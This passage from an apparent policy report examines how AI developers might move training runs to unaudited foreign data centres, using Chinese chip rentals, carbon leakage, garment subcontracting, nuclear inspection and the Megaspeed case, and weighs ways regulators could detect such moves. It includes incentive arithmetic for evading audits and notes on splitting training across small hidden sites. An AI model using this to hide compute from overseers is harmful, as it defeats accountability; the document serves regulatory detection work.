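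ByteDance wanted the compute for research outside China and for its customers worldwide. It earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, so it would have had some reason to use foreign data centres even if there were no export controls. It began leasing H100s from Aolani in February 2025, two months before the new limits on the H20, so those limits can't have started its move, although earlier ones may have.

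Moonshot was short of compute and had few places to get it, so it looked in Europe. CNBC reported in autumn 2026 that the company had discussed renting Blackwell chips, in groups of 8,000 or more, from neoclouds with European data centres. Two of CNBC's four sources said that Moonshot wanted the chips mainly to serve users, while a third also knew of interest in training. None said that the company had reached a deal, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026).

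Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had already accused Moonshot in July of using Blackwell servers in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot did not comment. One source said that the European talks continued after the accusation.

The table below compares five cases: ByteDance's plan in Malaysia, its talks about a data centre in Indonesia, Moonshot's talks in Europe, and rentals by the technology company Tencent and the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. Tan describes the two rentals, and The Decoder mentions the Indonesian talks. The last column estimates how long each cluster would need to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold in the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act. The estimates use 40% of an H100's rated speed for every chip. Blackwell chips are faster, so the real times would be shorter.

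| Developer and location | Chips | Reported status | Days to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at H100 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200 | Planned | 41 |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200 | $1.2 billion deal | 97 |
| Moonshot, Europe | 8,000 or more Blackwell | Talks | 183 |
| ByteDance, Indonesia | More than 7,000 B200 | Talks | 209 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell | In use | 636 |

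The projects range in size from a start-up's research cluster to one that could complete several frontier-scale training runs a year. Tan thinks INF Tech has enough chips to fine-tune an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. A regulator who counted rental deals would give INF Tech the same weight as ByteDance.

Nobody knows how much US compute Chinese companies rent through the cloud. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that they could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is based on reported rentals, and the upper figure on all the compute she thinks was commercially available to rent. She expects the true number to be near the lower figure if the reports are accurate. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute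 by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

### What the Chinese case can show about audits

The Chinese developers moved abroad to get chips that export controls kept them from importing, not to avoid audits. Chinese policy added to the shortage. Beijing approved imports of more than 400,000 Nvidia H200s in January 2026 but later blocked H200s at the border, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. A developer that stayed at home therefore had to do without the best hardware. An audit takes some time and money, which is a much weaker reason to leave, so the number of Chinese companies that moved doesn't indicate how many would move to escape auditors.

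The case is much better evidence of how easily training can move once a company has a reason. The engineers can stay where they are and use the chips remotely. Jacobs reports that customers could run large jobs in the South-East Asian data centres with few changes to their software. The shift was also quick, since the Financial Times' sources described it as a trend within about seven months of the April 2025 restrictions. An auditor who visits once a year could miss such a move.

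Under the proposed terms, Moonshot would have had to pay 30–50% more up front than a non-Chinese customer, according to one of CNBC's sources. Neoclouds and their lenders wanted protection in case Washington banned such deals. A larger deposit doesn't necessarily raise the total price, but a young company has to find the money before it can use any chips. Nvidia had also reportedly asked its cloud customers to sell no more than 49% of their services to Chinese companies. Moves can also be hard to reverse. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's future compute in contracts of five to seven years.

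Companies also acted before new rules arrived. On 12 November 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese firms were contacting foreign data centres to reserve capacity because they feared new American limits on remote access. The limits came four days later. Reuters cited three people familiar with the matter, who did not identify any company or give a number of chips. A government that announces an audit duty a year in advance could see a similar rush to sign leases at sites the duty would not cover.

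One part of the case does concern oversight. Chinese companies could legally rent compute inside the United States, yet they seem to have rented mainly in other countries. Tan thinks the most likely reason is that the US government can gather intelligence more easily within its own borders, though he acknowledges that there is little information about Chinese rentals inside the United States. If he is right, some customers chose their location partly to avoid US monitoring. He also warns that a ban covering only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent American ones.

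### When moving to avoid an audit pays

A company that considers only the money will move to avoid an audit if:

Burden avoided > cost of moving + (probability of detection × sanction)

Suppose an audit would cost a developer $20 million in total and moving would cost $5 million. If nobody notices the move, the developer saves $15 million. The expected sanction must exceed $15 million to deter the move. The developer would break even if the chance of detection equaled $15 million divided by the sanction.

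| Sanction | Detection needed to deter the move |
|---|---|
| $1 million | Impossible |
| $15 million | Even certain detection only removes the gain |
| $50 million | More than 30% |
| $300 million (3% of $10 billion in turnover) | More than 5% |

With a sanction of $1 million, the developer is $14 million ahead even if the regulator catches it every time. Illinois can fine a company at most $1 million the first time it skips an audit. A company facing that fine could openly refuse the audit without moving, pay the fine and save $19 million, leaving aside any effect on its reputation.

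The $20 million figure is invented, and audit fees alone would rarely come close to that amount. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million, which is less than the assumed cost of moving. The rest of the burden would have to come from staff time, the risk of an unfavourable finding and, above all, delay. A company with $10 billion in annual turnover takes in about $27 million a day, so even a short delay to an important product could cost it more than the audit fees. A regulator who wants to weaken the incentive to leave should therefore consider reducing waiting times before reducing fees.

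The incentive to move grows if the duty lasts for years, because moving is mostly a one-off cost while the audit burden returns every year. Over three years, the developer would save $60 million and pay $5 million to move. A single sanction of $300 million would deter the move only if the chance of detection over the whole period were above 18%, or about 6.5% a year. This assumes the developer keeps the full saving even if the regulator catches it early.

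Moving can save money. If the foreign chips were $8 million cheaper, Tarn would rent them even if there were no audits. Punishing Tarn for renting them would make little sense, and only a very large sanction would stop it from doing so.

If the audit duty follows the developer to any site, moving the compute avoids no burden. The left side of the test is then zero, and a developer that moved only to escape the audit would pay $5 million and gain nothing. Tarn might still go abroad for the cheaper chips, but its auditors would have the right to follow. It could avoid them only by hiding the new site, so the probability of detection still matters.

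Neither side knows that probability well. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, pointed out in June that cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or share what they knew with the government, so a developer could reasonably have guessed that its chance of being found was small. The test also treats companies as indifferent to risk, but not all managers are. A 5% chance of losing $300 million might deter a cautious board more than its average cost of $15 million would suggest.

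### What drives developers away and what holds them in place

Heim and Egan warned the US Commerce Department in 2023 that checks on cloud customers could encourage AI developers to rent from providers in less regulated countries. American cloud companies might also restructure and transfer their foreign data centres to owners outside US law. The government would then lose its authority over the chips and customers, even though neither had moved. Heim and Egan therefore recommended common rules with other countries that have many data centres, such as Japan, Singapore and EU members.

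Heim and Egan gave reasons why this forecast might take time to come true. American companies dominated the cloud market, data-protection laws tied some customers to particular places, and users got faster answers from nearby data centres. They expected these advantages to limit customer losses only "in the immediate term".

Their figures suggest that audit fees would add little to the pressure to move. They estimated that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost at least $350 million on H100s rented at 2023 prices. An AAL-2 audit would add about 0.3%. A 1% difference in the rental price would be more than three times the audit fee. A run at lower numerical precision would be cheaper, but whoever had the better price on chips would still have the advantage.

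Large developers can't easily move because they need so much power and capital. If all the chips that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 were H100s, they would need about 2.5 gigawatts, and very few places could soon supply that much. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would need more than $2.5 billion in hardware before it could train anything. Moving is also harder because a developer can't take its customers with it. Staff are a weaker constraint, since the Chinese companies could train abroad without moving their engineers.

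These constraints make it much harder to move a company's whole business than a single training run. Tarn's run needed 14.5 megawatts for 90 days and did not have to be near customers. OpenAI could not move its entire fleet abroad in a year, but it might well find room there for one run of that size. A regulator can expect large developers to stay in its jurisdiction while some of their most important work leaves audited sites.

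### Carbon leakage in California

In 2013, California began limiting the greenhouse gases that its power plants and other large emitters could release. Companies need permits for their emissions and can trade those permits with one another. California imports a lot of electricity, so a producer in a neighbouring state could increase its output and emissions while California's fell. Economists call this leakage, and it is closely related to displacement.

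Caron, Rausch and Winchester (2015) used an economic model to estimate leakage under two versions of California's emissions rules. If the rules ignored imported electricity, emissions elsewhere would rise by 45% of the amount that California cut. If the rules also covered imports and banned resource shuffling, leakage would be 9%. Both figures are simulated rather than measured, but the comparison suggests that a duty attached to what a market buys leaks much less than one attached to where the work takes place. A duty to audit every model sold in a market, wherever it was trained, follows the same principle.

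Reshuffling in the electricity industry is called resource shuffling. Suppose a Californian company buys power from a coal plant in Arizona. It cancels that contract and buys from a hydroelectric dam instead, while the dam's former customer takes the coal power. The Californian company reports lower emissions, but both plants run as before.

The ban on this practice became weaker than the model assumed. The initial rules prohibited shuffling outright, but the regulator later exempted a broad series of activities (Cullenward 2014, *Leakage in California's Carbon Market*). Trades in the market's first years were consistent with what Cullenward expected from the exemptions.

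Lo Prete, Tyagi and Hohl (2019), in *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the electricity sector*, studied power plants that run most of the time, using monthly data from 2009 to 2016. They compared the change at plants subject to the policy after the programme began with the change at other plants in the western grid. Their results supported the view that leakage occurred.

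IEMAC (2022), a committee that advises California on its carbon market, warned that comparing the state with its neighbours can overstate the policy's effect. If 10 units of generation move from California to Nevada, output falls by 10 in one state and rises by 10 in the other, so the gap between them changes by 20, twice the amount that moved. The committee also pointed out that the programme began at about the same time as the San Onofre nuclear plant closed and support for renewable energy increased. Both events changed which plants ran, regardless of the permit price.

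In *California's Cap-and-Trade Program and Emission Leakage in the Western Interconnection*, Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu (2024) tried to deal with some of these problems by pairing a market simulation with a statistical comparison of closely matched plants. They found a significant potential for leakage in the simulation and statistically weak evidence "consistent with some resource shuffling" in the real data. They suggest limiting companies' use of the default emission factor, a standard figure for imported power whose source the importer doesn't specify. Coal power reported this way looks cleaner than it is. An audit regime would create the same temptation if it let providers report large amounts of compute as "other use".

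The California Air Resources Board, which runs the programme, disagrees that shuffling has occurred. It cites falling emissions, more gas and zero-carbon generation, and the retirement of two-thirds of the coal capacity that once had contracts with California. A retired plant can't sell its power to anyone else, so the retirements are good evidence against shuffling at those plants. The evidence against shuffling across the whole programme is weaker, because emissions may have fallen for other reasons.

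The regulator and outside researchers still disagree after years of public data on individual power plants, and AI regulators have far less data. Electricity contracts are easier to swap than training runs because the power plants don't have to change anything. The closest match in AI is probably a cloud company moving customers between its own data centres, which it could do without buying a chip or signing a new lease.

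### Unauthorised subcontracting in clothing

Clothing brands inspect the factories that make their products, but a factory may pass an order to another factory without telling the brand. In *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2021) measured how often this happened, using records from a company in Asia that places orders for brands and keeps a list of factories that have passed a building inspection. They counted an order as unauthorised if a supplier sent it to a factory outside the list without informing the buyer.

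The data covered 32,477 orders from 226 factories for 30 buyers, delivered between October 2013 and May 2014. Suppliers had sent 36.4% of the orders to unauthorised factories, outside the inspection scheme. If all 226 factories had valid inspections, coverage would therefore have been 100% when measured by factory but about 64% when measured by order.

The researchers could see this because the intermediary's staff checked the quality of every order where it was being made. Suppliers told the staff the location, as they always had. The suppliers did not know that anyone was recording it, and the intermediary did not penalise them. If suppliers had expected a fine, some would probably have hidden the second factory, and the measured share would have been lower.

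Some factories never subcontracted without permission, some did so with every order, and the rest did it occasionally. A factory was 87% more likely to subcontract an order without permission if it had done so with the previous one. Price mattered less, with unauthorised subcontracting 9% more likely when an order paid 25% less than usual. It was 22% less likely when the buyer was a well-known brand, perhaps because these brands have more reputation to lose and would punish the supplier more severely.

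Caro and colleagues then tested whether a brand could have predicted the problem. They fitted a simple model to part of the data, and it correctly classified more than 82% of the remaining orders. Guessing that every order was authorised would have been right about 64% of the time. For suppliers with no recorded history, the model was right in 63–80% of cases. The predictions depended heavily on suppliers' past behaviour, and no regulator yet has a similar record for AI developers.

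The 36.4% figure comes from one intermediary's trade in mass-market clothes, mostly for lesser-known North American brands, and is not a forecast for AI. A factory can send a few hundred pyjamas to another site by van, whereas a frontier training run needs thousands of linked chips that few companies can supply. The data began six months after the Rana Plaza building collapse in Bangladesh, which killed 1,129 people and increased scrutiny of the whole industry, so the researchers think their figures may understate what was normal. Unauthorised factories are not necessarily dangerous, and unaudited data centres may also be well run.

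The study also doesn't show that suppliers subcontracted to avoid inspections. They may have had too many orders, or found someone who could do the work more cheaply. Similarly, a developer may rent chips abroad because its own data centre is full.

More inspections might not have helped. Caro and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Plambeck and Taylor, who found that when a supplier can probably hide its subcontracting, more auditing can lead it to put more effort into hiding the subcontracting instead of stopping it. In the incentive test, the company would be spending money to reduce its chance of detection. A regulator could cause the same effect by making audits at Tarn's old site stricter without having any way to learn about new sites.

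## Finding out that activity has moved

A regulator could start looking for Tarn's new site by comparing the compute used to train a developer's newest model with the most that the developer's audited sites could have supplied. If the model needed much more, the developer probably did some of the training elsewhere.

### Comparing a new model with the audited sites

An H100 can perform about 990 teraFLOP per second at 16-bit precision, a common setting for training. That is half the 8-bit speed assumed for Tarn's run. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the 16-bit speed to define which groups of chips governments should register. MIRI has proposed an international halt to developing superhuman AI until it can be done safely.

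Suppose a developer's audited sites hold 10,000 H100s that can run at 40% of their rated speed for 90 days:

10,000 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

If the developer then releases a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, those sites could have supplied less than a third of the compute in 90 days. A 90-day run of that size needs about 32,500 H100s, so the developer either trained for much longer or used chips that the auditors haven't seen.

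If the developer doesn't publish the model's training compute, an outsider can estimate it for most language models by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training run, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens would need about 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and other later training. If the developer keeps both numbers secret, the outsider has to guess from the model's price, speed and test results, and the error can be much larger.

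Errors on both sides of the comparison can make a threefold gap disappear. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Audited sites could supply (FLOP) | Model needed (FLOP) | Model ÷ sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit precision, 40% of rated speed | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.2 |
| 8-bit precision instead | 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.6 |
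| 50% of rated speed instead | 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.3 |
| True model compute is half the estimate | 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.65 |

A regulator could ask the developer for an explanation whenever the best estimate of the ratio is above 1. It should treat the gap as evidence of another site only if the ratio stays above 1 under the assumptions most favourable to the developer.

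Tarn would be a borderline case. Its new model took 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at 8-bit precision, exactly what the old site could have supplied in 90 days if every chip had been free. Half of those chips were busy serving users, so the site could have supplied only half that compute in 90 days. The regulator would need the site's usage logs to know this. Even with the logs, Tarn could say that the run had lasted six months, long enough for the spare chips to finish it.

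The check is nearly useless for the largest developers, which have far more chips than one run needs. If auditors covered only a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, that tenth could still supply 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 17 days. For a company this size, auditors need compute accounting at the declared sites to find out whether the run used the chips there.

The same arithmetic in reverse gives the time a regulator has to notice a new cluster. ByteDance planned to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. If each has a rated 16-bit speed of 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and runs at 40% of that speed, together they would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 36 days. The earlier estimate of 41 days used the slower H100's 8-bit speed. If the regulator learns about new sites from quarterly reports, the run could be over before the report arrives.

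### Seven signals and their false alarms

The capacity check is one of several signals that training may have moved. In the table, a false alarm is a signal caused by something other than unaudited training. The ratings in the last column are judgements, not measured rates.

| Signal | What it detects | What it misses | Who may collect it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity check | A model too large for the audited sites | Extra sites of a developer with spare audited capacity | Anyone; auditors can do it more accurately | Common unless the gap is several-fold |
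| Notice of a new provider | A move that the developer admits | A move that nobody reports | Regulators and auditors, if a law or contract requires notice | Common, as most changes are commercial |
| Chip sales and imports | Large deliveries to a company or country | Resale, smuggling and the final user | Export and customs authorities; researchers where records are public | Very common |
| Power use | A busy site, or an "idle" one that is working | Small sites; what the computers are doing | Electricity suppliers; regulators with legal powers | Common |
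| Satellite images | New large buildings and cooling equipment | Small sites; new tenants in old buildings | Anyone who can buy images | Rare for the building, common for its use |
| Chip location checks | Chips that can't prove they are where their owner says | Who uses the chips, and for what | Chipmakers or governments, with the owner's consent or under a law | Unknown; slow networks would cause some |
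| Staff reports | The purpose of an undisclosed project | Projects whose few staff stay silent | Regulators, auditors and journalists | Variable; someone has to check each report |

Notices are the easiest signal to interpret because the developer names the provider and the site. But neither the Illinois act nor the FRONTIER Act requires developers to list their data centres in their registrations, so a regulator can't count on receiving a notice.

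### Sales, import and loan records

Trade records can reveal large purchases by little-known companies. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company records for restricted Nvidia chips bound for China. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 of the chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that had passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

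These finds are a tiny share of the likely total. At about $30,000 per chip, the price the universities paid, the 50 shipments would have held around 440 chips, while Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the smuggled stock is 290,000 H100-equivalents. C4ADS acknowledges that its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the documents. A regulator can therefore use such records to find leads, but a search that finds nothing is very weak evidence that no smuggling took place.

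Tarn's chips are a different problem, because they are legal. A customs record would show a small cloud company importing servers, as many cloud companies do. Tarn's name wouldn't appear in it, and the servers might have arrived a year before Tarn rented them.

New American export rules will create more official records. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the rules announced on 16 November 2026 require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt only if they meet reporting requirements. An audit regulator would still need permission to see these records, since the Commerce Department collects them to enforce export controls.

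Lenders also keep useful records, because they want to know exactly what they could seize if a borrower stopped paying. In November 2026, Bloomberg found the serial number of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in documents for a loan to a Shanghai company. A public warranty database listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reported that Gigabyte would not say who had bought the rack. Bloomberg had established the rack's location and manufacturer, but not how it got there.

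### Power use and satellite images

A cluster of 32,500 H100s, enough for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days, would need only about 47 megawatts. Epoch AI, which relies partly on satellite images, could easily miss a site of that size. Satellite images are even less useful when a developer rents space in an existing building, because nothing outside has to change.

Electricity records can fill part of this gap, because a supplier knows how much power each large customer draws. A sudden rise at a half-empty data centre is worth asking about, but a retailer's recommendation system can cause the same rise as a training run.

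### Chip location checks

A location check can test whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply reaches a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. It could be in a data centre in Johor, just across the Malaysian border, but not in one in China.

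A quick reply can prove that a chip is near a server, but a slow reply can't by itself prove that the chip has moved, because a congested network also causes delay. The check's accuracy also depends on having servers close to the declared sites.

The chip has to prove its identity too, or another machine could respond in its place. Scher and Thiergart explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that it would do this with a secret digital key stored in the hardware. They thought location checks would probably require more secure chips, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. They expected manufacturers to build the function into new chips or add a second processor beside existing ones. Inspectors could start counting chips in person straight away, but only if owners let them in.

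The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory. The bill would require chipmakers to track advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

The industry disagrees about whether this is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests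 for comment. A private remark that engineers could build a system is weak evidence that it would work on millions of chips.

The draft bill allows chips to be tracked through building inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips themselves. A company's statement about its own chips adds little, because that statement is what the regulator wants to check. If chipmakers can satisfy the law with statements alone, it will do little to help a regulator find unaudited sites.

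The bill came close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century.

Reliable location data could confirm that Tarn's 10,000 chips are where the cloud company says they are. An audit regulator would still have to compare that location with its list of audited sites and then ask the cloud company who was using the chips.

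### Reports from staff

An engineer at Tarn could tell a regulator which model the new chips were training and why the company had chosen the site. No other signal in the table can reveal a company's intentions. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, including those about AI models and chip production.

The chance that someone reports a project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person has an independent 1% chance of coming forward, the chance of at least one report is about 63% when 100 people know and about 10% when 10 people know. Real people influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative. Staff are also more likely to report something they think is wrong, and Tarn's engineers might see an ordinary cloud contract and have no reason to report it.

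Combining signals reduces false alarms. Suppose 100 of 2,000 developers have moved training to unaudited sites. A capacity check flags 70 of those 100, but also 380 of the other 1,900, so only 16% of the flagged developers have moved. The regulator then checks the flagged developers' import records, which raise suspicion about half of those that moved and 5% of those that didn't. That leaves 35 that moved and 19 that didn't, so 65% of the developers still under suspicion have moved. But the regulator has now missed 65 of the 100 that moved. The improvement also depends on the two methods making unrelated mistakes, which they wouldn't if both used the same estimate of chip sales.

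### Hidden data centres and training across many sites

A developer might also split a training run among several small data centres, each too small to attract attention. Researchers have studied this mainly for treaties between rival governments, where violators would be more determined than Tarn and inspectors would have more power than any current AI auditor.

Scher and Thiergart, who work at MIRI but wrote in a personal capacity, recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. They think secret data centres may be hard to find, and better methods of distributed training will let many data centres work as one. Chips are easier to follow because only a few companies make them. Inspectors would locate chips at the factory or through declarations, then track them with cameras, visits or location checks.

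They give 5,000 chips as an example of a group that could contribute to a large distributed run. By the arithmetic above, seven such groups of H100s could supply 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days if the distance between them did not slow the training. Each group would need only about seven megawatts. The two researchers therefore warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

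They also point out that the rules affect where people train. Developers who are free to train large models will probably use a few large data centres, while a ban would push violators to train secretly across many sites. An audit requirement gives developers much less reason to hide than a ban does, so a regulator can reasonably start with large sites.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over distant sites with very little loss of efficiency. Under that assumption, checks must reach small data centres as well as large ones. The report concludes that states can't yet verify each other's compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. They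 would need to install special verification hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre that both sides trusted.

Satellites and intelligence services play a limited part in that plan. Harack and colleagues think these sources can show the broad outline of another country's activities, such as its investment in power and computing, but not reliably what its computers are doing. Inspectors would need the other government's cooperation to learn that.

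MIRI is more confident about catching secret distributed training. Its proposed treaty would make owners register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a limit 625 times lower than Tarn's 10,000. A violator might stay below the limit by linking many small groups over the internet, so a MIRI researcher built a simulator to estimate how well this would work. The proposed remedy is to limit each group's total memory as well as its speed. That would nearly double the violator's costs and require five times as many locations, which MIRI estimates would number in the tens of thousands.

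With so many locations, the violator would need to hide chips from the initial count, keep every technician quiet and get through surprise inspections undetected. MIRI concludes that the operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. Its post summarises an unpublished report, and its simulator extrapolates from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried, so the cost estimates are less certain than the conclusion suggests.

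MIRI and Oxford disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly address different questions. MIRI considers whether inspectors would find a huge secret network after governments had registered most of the world's chips. Harack and colleagues at Oxford consider whether inspectors could prove that the computing in known data centres follows the rules. Inspectors could find the network easily and still be unable to check the computing. The two do disagree about distributed training, which Harack and colleagues assume is almost as efficient as ordinary training and MIRI expects to be costly.

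All three documents agree that verification is possible, but they aren't completely independent, because Aaron Scher co-wrote the 2024 report, contributed to the Oxford report and reviewed the 2026 work. He may well be right, but a regulator shouldn't count them as three separate confirmations.

A regulator looking for Tarn in 2026 would have no register of chips and no right to make surprise inspections abroad, though it might still hear from a whistleblower. MIRI is confident about a world with much stronger rules, so the Oxford report's answer of "not yet" is a better guide to current audits.

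### Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with links to an Alibaba subsidiary, shows how hard it can be to check even a known customer. US authorities are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the authorities have not disclosed any charges. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer* notes that the investigation has not established wrongdoing.

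Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between the company's founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Bloomberg also reported that Megaspeed's imports didn't match the capacity of its declared data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. This resembles the capacity check, except that Bloomberg started with the chips and looked for enough buildings to hold them.

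The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, American officials and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list.

Nvidia also sent its own staff to Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee under oath in December 2026 that the staff had found no evidence of diversion. When senators pressed him, he added that some chips were still in boxes and that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia inspect some of them. Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on the list after learning this, according to the testimony in Malaysiakini's *Nvidia*. The visit therefore couldn't account for every chip, although this doesn't prove that any were diverted.

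Later statements left more questions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarises what Bloomberg found:

- In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December, it said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but not how many chips it had found there.
- Nvidia told the US government that it had visited eight data-centre operators. Two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.
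- Nvidia gave officials a count of the chips sold to Megaspeed through other hardware companies. The count was 50,000 too low.
- Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after the sales ban. Nvidia says the ban is still in place.

The error of 50,000 is in the count of chips sold, so it doesn't mean that 50,000 chips are missing. But anyone checking the warehouses against Nvidia's figure could have accounted for every chip in it and still overlooked 50,000 others. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could supply about 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days, enough for a frontier training run.

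The imports after the ban don't prove that Nvidia broke it. Nvidia's chips usually reach data centres through server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, which sell directly or through other companies. Nvidia had reportedly asked Dell and Super Micro to check that customers in South-East Asia still had their servers (Fortune, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, 2025).

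On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" that the company and its affiliates could divert advanced technology, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The department's statement of risk is not a finding that diversion took place. The Shanghai data centre where Bloomberg traced the rack of Blackwell chips has links to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent chips there, according to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*.

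Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia wants to ‘get to the bottom’* reports that Huang told senators he wanted to "get to the bottom of this", after earlier saying there was no evidence against Megaspeed. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Neither company is independent of the result, because Megaspeed is paying for its own count and Nvidia was checking its largest customer in the region. Huang has also admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive.

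Even a perfect count of chips goes out of date as soon as someone moves one. The smugglers who allegedly supplied DeepSeek reportedly removed chips from foreign data centres only after inspectors from server companies had approved the sites. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) repeated this claim, which came from unnamed sources. If the claim is true, auditors need to visit sites repeatedly or monitor them continuously between visits.

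Nvidia's checks also covered where the chips were, not who was using them. Alibaba's subsidiary had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in South-East Asia, according to a source in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba denies that the subsidiary diverted any chips. Even if all of Megaspeed's chips were in their declared locations, an audit regulator would still need to find out which models Megaspeed's customers had trained on them.

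### Nuclear inspection after Iraq

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had mainly checked the nuclear material that governments declared, to make sure nobody had diverted it to weapons. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme that these checks had not revealed, even though part of it was at a site they had been visiting regularly.

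The IAEA then began to look for undeclared activity as well. In 1997, its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which countries can choose to accept. Countries that do must declare more of their nuclear industry, including research and equipment manufacturing, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material, and the agency compares each country's declarations with satellite images and trade information.

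AI auditors are still mostly at the earlier stage, checking the models and sites that a developer shows them. They could copy the wider declarations and short-notice visits, and they have the advantage that a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips. But a training run leaves nothing like the uranium particles that inspectors can find on a wall years later. Once Tarn returns its rented chips, the evidence is in company records and people's memories, so an auditor needs the right to see those records before Tarn or its provider deletes them.

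## Writing audit duties that follow the activity

An auditor can demand records of Tarn's foreign training run only if a duty to keep and show them already applied at the new site. Attaching that duty to a named data centre is the weakest option, because Tarn can end the duty by leaving the building. The duty can instead attach to the developer and its corporate group, the model, the compute provider, the chips, or access to a market.

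| Duty attached to | Moves it survives | Moves that can end it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and its group | Any change of provider, site, chips or subsidiary | A spin-off or sale; a parent company that relocates | Fines and court orders in the home country |
| Model | Any change of place, and a sale if the duty passes to the buyer | Training a successor that counts as a new model | Orders against releasing or running the model |
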